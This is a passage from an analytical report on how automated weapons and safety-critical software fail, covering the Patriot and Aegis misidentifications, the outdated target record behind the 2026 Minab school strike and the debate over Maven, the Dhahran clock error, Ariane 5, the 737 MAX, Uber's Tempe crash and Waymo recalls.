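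Other failures occurred outside the Patriot's software. The Tornado's cockpit gave no warning of some power failures in the transponder, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the mission. The crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriots were.

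The inquiry was most certain about the transponder, stating that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. Its criticism of the classification criteria is plausible but harder to check. The published summary gives no numerical limits for the profile, so outsiders cannot calculate whether one based on Iraqi missiles would have excluded this descent.

Ding cites a finding by the weapons analyst Paul Scharre that operational tests had already revealed the risk of a Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training, so the crew relied on the classification without having been told that the test results gave reason to doubt it.

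### Supervision by a person

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for the Patriot itself was to give operators more involvement and control. But the crew who shot down the Tornado could already have chosen not to fire. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, helps explain why they fired. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the design of a system's displays can contribute to this bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

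Hawley led an Army review of Patriot operators after the shootdowns. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general who requested it complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" and described the crews' work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. People are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens, and they lose skill at tasks the machine does for them. Crews whose training includes few false alarms also have little chance to learn that the system can be wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

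Hawley traces some of this trust to the automatic mode's history. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace where it was much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 war, in which it believed the Patriot had performed very well against Scuds. It then cut the crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the later official findings on training and trust support him.

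A much deadlier mistake by the US Navy suggests that operators should not simply trust their machines less. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew mistook the plane for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending as it approached. Four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

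Ding gives two possible reasons for the false report that the airliner was descending. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of the descending Navy plane. The operators may instead have misread the airliner's decreasing distance from the ship as its altitude. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had fought unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

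Investigators blamed human error, but a system that reassigns a track number without alerting its operators makes that error much easier. The crew also had reason to fear holding fire. In May 1987 the captain of another American warship, USS Stark, decided not to engage an Iraqi jet, which then fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then loosened its rules of engagement.

Telling the Patriot crew to doubt its machine might have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to its own. A supervisor can improve on a machine's classification only with evidence the machine has not already used and time to consider it. The Patriot crew had very little of either. The Vincennes crew had access to the decisive evidence, but in a form that was hard to read in four minutes during a gunfight.

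Removing people from the decision would not obviously have worked better. In automatic mode, a Patriot would presumably have fired at the Tornado anyway. Aegis could measure the airliner's altitude but could not determine what type of aircraft it was, so a person had to judge that. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, who had the same radar data through a link, judged correctly and held his fire because, in the words of an account that Bode and Watts quote, the plane "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

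### Changes after 2003

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, forbade their crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was the bluntest change and the most effective. The Patriots did not fire again in that phase of the war, so there were no more shootdowns. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley says the order effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

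The Army changed the Patriot's software and displays, added checks before a launch, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training substantially. Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a friend-or-foe check after each take-off. After the Vincennes incident, the U.S. Navy spent seven years on research that led to clearer Aegis displays.

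It is less clear whether the Army changed the criteria that the Tornado had matched. No recommendation in the British summary addresses them directly, though one was to give the American investigators the inquiry's full report. McCarthy still recommended narrower criteria a decade later, but he relied on the published reports and may not have known of any changes the Army kept secret.

Air-defence crews have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carried Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. In 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down an American fighter, and the pilot ejected, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously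 shot down* (2026).

New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the Kuwaiti case as a warning about automated weapons. That may prove right, but the shootdown alone is not evidence of an encoding error, because a dead transponder or a misread screen can have the same result as a bad target profile. Alex Abraham's *Iran war* (Gulf News, 2026) counts four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire by 7 December. Not all such losses involve ground-based air defence. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an F-16 pilot had to eject on 4 December because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

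## Wrong and outdated target data

A target record can be wrong for years before anyone uses it in an attack, whereas the Patriot's computer misclassified aircraft within seconds of detecting them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missile seems to have worked as designed. The record that led to the attack described the building as military, but it had been a school for about ten years.

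### From a building to a set of coordinates

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of places that American forces might attack. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that each place has its own number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. When a war is likely, staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them.

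The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its content by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

To prepare a strike on a fixed target, an analyst marks an aim point on a satellite image and measures its latitude, longitude and height. Planners load these coordinates into the weapon, but not the reasons for choosing the building, so the coordinates are the same whether it is a barracks or a school. The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, can compare the ground below it with stored images to correct its course, but it does not use this comparison to check who is inside the building.

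Better guidance makes a false record more dangerous to whoever is at the aim point. Engineers often describe a weapon's accuracy by the radius c within which half of its shots land. If the shots scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the probability of landing within a distance r is

1 − 0.5^((r/c)²).

Suppose the building at the aim point extends 15 metres in every direction. A weapon with a circular error probable (c) of 100 metres has about a 1.5% chance of hitting it, and one with a c of 10 metres has a 79% chance. Better guidance reduces random scatter but doesn't correct an error in the target record, so a second missile given the same coordinates is aimed at the same wrong place.

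### The strike on Minab

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. The Washington Post's satellite analysis dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website.

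In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, that tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its record. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

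The New York Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared. If so, the images already showed these changes, and the failure came from how people read them or passed on what they saw.

What the record said is less clear. The Decoder reports that the building was classified as a naval facility. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building was an approved target listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area but could not say whether someone had confused the two. Either account would make this a data error.

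The war began at about 9:40 that morning, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that was ten times what was possible before Maven. Planners had added hundreds of locations to the target set in the weeks before the war, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

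In Minab, teachers called parents to collect their children early. The missile struck between 10:30 and 11:30, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, reported in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The mission concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. AP had been unable to verify how many munitions hit the school.

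The mission also found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or a blast spreading from the base. Satellite images support this. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight detonation points in the compound, five of them consistent with a munition that entered through a roof. But the crew could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission accused the United States of an indiscriminate attack, and its finding about the aim point is what one would expect if the crew had accurate coordinates and a false description of the building.

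Staff had a chance to catch the error shortly before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers usually recheck targets chosen in advance 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for detailed image comparison. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison at Minab. American doctrine also provides for vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional, although a former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

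Albergotti thought reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Later reporting by CNN casts doubt on this. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

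If rechecking one target takes two hours, rechecking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or two eight-hour days for 125 analysts. The Israeli army said the two countries had already spent "thousands of hours" identifying places to strike. By this rough estimate, a delay for a full recheck would have involved a large but not unreasonable amount of work, and the alerts could have helped staff decide which targets to recheck first.

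### What officials have confirmed

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also said that day that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). This appears to be the closest a named American official has come to accepting responsibility. About a month later, President Trump told reporters that he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike.

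Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to withhold the Minab school report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained its operations within a month.

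The UN mission's findings are official, but they rest on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong even without the mission's findings, because video shows a Tomahawk diving into the compound and neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks.

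The explanation for the strike is much less well supported. Reports of the 2019 note, the unlinked tool and the alerts that commanders bypassed all come from unnamed officials. Several news organisations have published compatible accounts, but some may have spoken to the same people. An official with access to the inquiry could also have reasons to blame an old database or a rival office.

Reports of the death toll range from 156, the figure given by Minab's prosecutor, to 182, the figure in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carries CNN's reporting. Iranian state media first reported around 150 deaths, later at least 175, and most often 168. The best-documented count is by Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimated a total of 157 to 168. Iran's early breakdown was inconsistent. Amnesty International's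 *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes an announcement of "at least 110" dead schoolchildren, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it lists add up to 120.

### The dispute over Maven

The Maven Smart System is decision-support software that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon's Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another program ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them. A user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. CSIS cites a series of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

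Accounts of what Maven did in Iran differ. The Washington Post's sources said it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reported that Claude, an Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers.

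In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, rather than new technology, had probably caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed and blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have found the school. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for decades for a war with Iran.

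By September the account had changed. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting, says that Pentagon investigators named over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

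The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false record and failed to correct it. But if staff relied on Maven to catch stale records, and nobody had built or ordered that function, then neither the staff nor the system was checking for them. This would be an unusual kind of automation bias, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the records were current. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays a similar argument, that Maven adopted the wrong classification and passed it on without verification.

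CNN's reporting complicates this, because its sources said alerts did appear. Those alerts may have come from another program, or they may have concerned the age of many records at once, while staff looked to Maven for errors in particular records. The published accounts don't settle which. The remedy depends on whether people failed to specify a needed warning or ignored one that appeared, which would be a failure of command.

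Even a well-designed warning inside Maven might have missed the 2019 note, because Maven may not have had access to the analyst's tool. Maven could still have compared the target list with public maps. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

The Pentagon may also be unable to say exactly what Maven contributed. After an American strike in Iraq in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not determine whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If nobody records which suggestions came from software, investigators have to depend on what staff remember.

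### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people. No AI was involved. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that July that the agency had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, as a target. He said the CIA had the right street address but needed coordinates.

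A CIA officer estimated the building's position from the numbering of addresses on nearby parallel streets. Soldiers use this kind of method for land navigation, and it gives only an approximate location. The officer's estimate fell on the embassy, a few hundred metres from the agency. Reviewers then checked the coordinates against databases of places that NATO should not hit, but these still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the location with colleagues before the attack but failed to stop it.

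China has never accepted that the Belgrade bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, the weapons followed their data, as they did at Minab, but the record had the wrong coordinates for a correctly described target. At Minab, the coordinates led to the intended building, but the record described it incorrectly.

### Afghanistan, 2001

On 5 December 2001 an American air controller north of Kandahar was directing strikes on a Taliban position. He was using a GPS receiver to work out the target's coordinates when its battery ran down. Vernon Loeb reported in The Washington Post in March 2002 that the controller replaced the battery without realising that the receiver would then display its own position. He passed those coordinates to a B-52, which dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on that position. The bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan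 allies.

The false record was only minutes old. The receiver had worked as designed. Showing its own position when someone switches it on is sensible for a navigation device, but people also used this one to send targets to bombers. The design was poor for that purpose because the number on the screen did not look wrong. A blank screen would have made the controller enter the target again.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

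Armed forces have several checks against false target data. The table gives a judgement of how each would have worked in the three cases if staff had applied it properly.

| Check | Minab | Belgrade | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on the target record | Probably | No | No |
| No-strike list | Only if it included the school | Only if it had the new address | Only if it included friendly troops |
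| Fresh imagery | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Positive identification of the target | Yes, with direct observation | Only from the ground | No |
| Second measurement of the coordinates | No | Yes | Yes |

An expiry date forces someone to review a record after a set time. If 1% of military sites change use each year, about 10 records in 1,000 will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten. Common Dreams notes that the intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was more than a decade old. An expiry date on the Belgrade target would not have helped, because the CIA had only just nominated it, but one on the embassy's own entry might have prompted someone to find its new address.

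Expiry dates are also less useful if any review of a record renews them, because a careless review then makes an erroneous record appear current. Minab illustrates this weakness, since staff had reportedly reviewed the school building several times. A more useful rule would require the reviewer to state what evidence supports the current classification and when it was collected.

A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as schools, hospitals and embassies. Software can compare it with a target list in moments, but won't flag a protected site that is missing from the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that people there knew the American list was out of date, and that Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre's work on it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth made a 90% cut to the teams that help compile such lists.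 A full staff might still not have added the school before February, since nobody had done so in the years before the cuts.

Both lists can also inherit the same error. In Belgrade, reviewers consulted several databases, but none had the embassy's new location, so their agreement was weak evidence that the target was correct. Public sources could provide a more independent comparison. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets against services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. If this flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, analysts would need 100 hours to examine the 50 flagged targets at two hours each. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could add a false school to one, so a conflict should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal of the target.

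Recent satellite images help when a change of use is visible from above. At Minab, comparing them with images from before 2013 would have shown the new wall and entrances. In Belgrade, Tenet said, satellite images gave no sign that the building was an embassy, so a newer one would have shown the same office block.

American rules of engagement commonly require positive identification, meaning that forces must be reasonably certain an object is a legitimate military target before they attack it. This requirement overlaps with the legal duty of target verification. Its protection depends on what evidence is accepted. If a database entry is enough, the check repeats any error in the database. An hour of drone video over Minab on a school morning would probably have shown children arriving. But the air controller in Afghanistan could have passed this check and still directed the bomb to his own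 position, because he had identified the right enemy position and then sent the wrong coordinates.

A second check would have caught that error. The controller could have plotted the coordinates on a map, or software could have compared them with his own position and prompted him to confirm them. The software should not block the strike automatically, because troops sometimes need bombs dropped close to them. In Belgrade, a second analyst using a better method should have found that the coordinates didn't match the street address. At Minab, however, repeating the measurement would only have confirmed the location of the wrong building.

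Most of these checks only produce a warning, which a commander in a hurry can override. An expired record could instead block a strike until a named officer accepts the old evidence or an analyst replaces it. Some legitimate targets would escape during the delay, especially on the first day of a campaign, when commanders want to hit aircraft and missiles before the enemy can move them. The delay matters much less for a building, which will still be there when the analyst has finished.

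## Arithmetic, units and missing cases in software

The weapons at Minab and Belgrade went where they were directed, but the records used to direct them were false. Software can also fail when every record is correct, because it rounds a number, uses the wrong unit or encounters a situation its designers did not account for. Many of the best-documented examples come from rockets, airliners and self-driving cars, where investigators usually publish far more than armed forces do.

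### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot's clock error let through an Iraqi Scud, which hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Scud killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains why.

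When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around that position. The computer classifies an object that appears inside the window as a Scud, but loses the missile if the window is in the wrong place.

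The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction (0.000110011001100...), much as one third is in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers had to cut it short. The auditors' figures match a stored value of 838,860 / 8,388,608, which keeps 23 binary digits after the point. The error per tick is therefore

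0.1 − 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The resulting shift in the window depends on the missile's speed, and published distances are based on different speeds. GAO lists a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. But the same report gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of 575 metres.

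| Hours running | Clock error | Shift at 2,000 m/s | Shift at 1,676 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 115 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 575 m |

Either distance was far too large. Israeli data showed that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. At the same rate, the shift after 100 hours would be 250%.

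The prediction depends on the interval between two detections, so if both times are wrong by 0.34 seconds, the errors cancel. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, gave an explanation in SIAM News in 1992 for why they did not. When programmers adapted the Patriot to ballistic missiles, they wrote a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it everywhere. The error remained because the computer was subtracting a time converted by one routine from a time converted by the other, and the partial correction made the arithmetic worse.

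This was an implementation error, because the program did not compute the time the specification called for. The designers had built the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and they expected its batteries to move every few hours. After four hours, the resulting error against an aircraft at that speed would have been about nine metres, which would have done little harm.

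The US Army was warned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the Scud struck, by data from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use recorders for fear of shutting the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and on the 21st it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but gave no number of hours. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target, and did not use the Israeli data to calculate the limit, which was about 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

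The clock error explains why the battery didn't fire, but it's uncertain whether its missiles would have stopped the Scud, since analysts still dispute how well Patriots performed in that war. If an autonomous weapon were tracking a lorry moving at 20 metres per second, the same 0.34-second error would shift the predicted position by only about seven metres. An arithmetic error can therefore be harmless against a slow target and disastrous against a fast one. A limit on running time has to be stated as a number, and preferably enforced by the software.

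### Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996 (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). Its guidance units contained code from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. Both guidance units ran the same code and shut down, as their specification required, the backup 72 milliseconds before the active unit. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles.

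*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry Lions chaired, found that the routine that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The news site btw.media adds that engineers had left the new rocket's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification, and had simulated the units' output in tests instead of running the real ones. A second copy of the same software does not protect against such a specification error, but a test with the real units on the new trajectory would probably have exposed it. Armed forces take a similar risk when they move a target profile to a new theatre, or fit a recogniser trained on one aircraft's camera to another aircraft.

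NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs used different units. A contractor's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. The interface specification required newton-seconds, so the error was in the contractor's implementation. Because one pound-force second is 4.45 newton-seconds, the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The spacecraft passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226, too low to survive. Navigators had noticed for months that the numbers were inconsistent, but they raised the problem informally and nobody resolved it.

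Target data also pass between programs. A latitude of 33 degrees 30 minutes is 33.5 in decimal degrees. A program that reads it as 33.30 would put the target about 22 kilometres too far south, and the result would still look like an ordinary latitude.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

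Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the aircraft had both a steep angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The tail has less effect at those speeds, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also removed the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without much g-force. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so a false reading from that sensor could now trigger it in ordinary flight.

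The limit applied to each command separately, so repeated commands could exceed it in total. MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots used their trim switches to correct it. On the Indonesian flight, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor jumped to about 75 degrees, far outside the normal range for an airliner, while the other read about 15.

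MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so the error was in the specification, which did not cover a disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing's later version compares the sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows only one command each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome that command.

Raising the limit also made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees per second, so under the original limit it stopped after about two seconds whatever the pilots did. Under the new limit it could continue for about nine seconds. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

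A US House committee published that result in 2020, along with a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. People at Boeing had therefore seen both parts of the problem. Regulators had less chance to see it, because the safety analysis Boeing had given them still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees, according to a 2019 Seattle Times report.

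An armed force could make a comparable change by extending a drone's search from one hour to nine, or by letting it attack on camera evidence alone when it previously also needed a radar match. Either change might take a few keystrokes, but the evidence that the old version was safe would no longer apply, and someone would have to repeat the analysis of what happens when a sensor fails.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

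On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs:

| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected her and labelled her a vehicle |
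| 5.2 seconds | Changed the label to "other" and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Labelled her unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Labelled her a bicycle moving into the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | Began to slow down and sounded an alarm |

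The sensors had detected her when the car was still more than 100 metres away. But the software had no provision for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian.

Each time the software changed an object's label, it also discarded useful evidence. It predicted the object's path from earlier positions, but only those recorded under the current label. Just after a change it had one position, which was not enough to calculate speed, so it used a default for the new label. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg would have covered about six metres between the first detection and the start of the delay, but the software repeatedly treated her as stationary.

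Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres while the software checked the hazard again and the person in the driver's seat had a chance to take over. When the delay ended, the software calculated that full braking would no longer prevent a collision, and in that case it was programmed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. If the car had braked immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the speed at impact would have been about 18 miles per hour instead of 39, by a rough calculation.

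These were all specification errors. Uber's engineers could have known before the fatal crash that people cross roads away from crosswalks, and logs of earlier drives could have shown how often labels changed. The delay was a choice about thresholds, in which Uber accepted a later response to real hazards in return for fewer needless stops. That trade-off depended on an alert operator, but the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

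Losing a person's tracking history would be particularly dangerous in a weapon that attacks people. Suppose a soldier drops his rifle, raises his hands and walks behind a wall. The law of war forbids attacking him, but if the software gives him a new label when he reappears and discards his earlier record, it loses the evidence that he has surrendered.

Designers of most weapons can include more checks before an attack than Uber could before braking, because a drone usually circles while it waits, whereas a car keeps moving towards the hazard. Systems such as the Phalanx are an exception because they have only seconds to stop a missile.

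### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its cars and updates their software itself. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls vehicles over a safety defect must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the only remedy is new software. Readers can use Waymo's filings to examine whether a car failed to detect something, or detected it and lacked the right rule for responding. The filings concern particular situations and are compatible with the low overall crash rates the company reports.

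| Recall | What the cars did | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | Hit barriers across the road | Perception, response or both |
| School buses, December 2025 | Moved off while a bus was still loading | Missing rule |
| Floods, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Missing rule |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | Drove into construction zones | Both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Drove into closed lanes | Probably both |
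| Traffic officers, November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | Probably a missing rule |

In the clearest case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The sensors had worked, but the specification evidently allowed the car to continue when it should have stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Like the limits on where and when a weapon can operate, this gave the cars fewer chances to make the mistake but did not correct the rule.

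NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo vehicles and objects such as gates and chains from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which injured anyone. In the report, Waymo attributed the collisions to either how its software detected the object or how it responded, without saying which.

The school-bus recall shows how two reasonable rules can conflict. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, including buses. That rule had not caused this conflict until August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

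NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a specification error, because Waymo's cars had detected the buses but nobody had made staying stopped take priority. An engineer could have tested the new prediction method by itself and found it an improvement, but finding the fault required testing the whole car beside a loading bus. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October.

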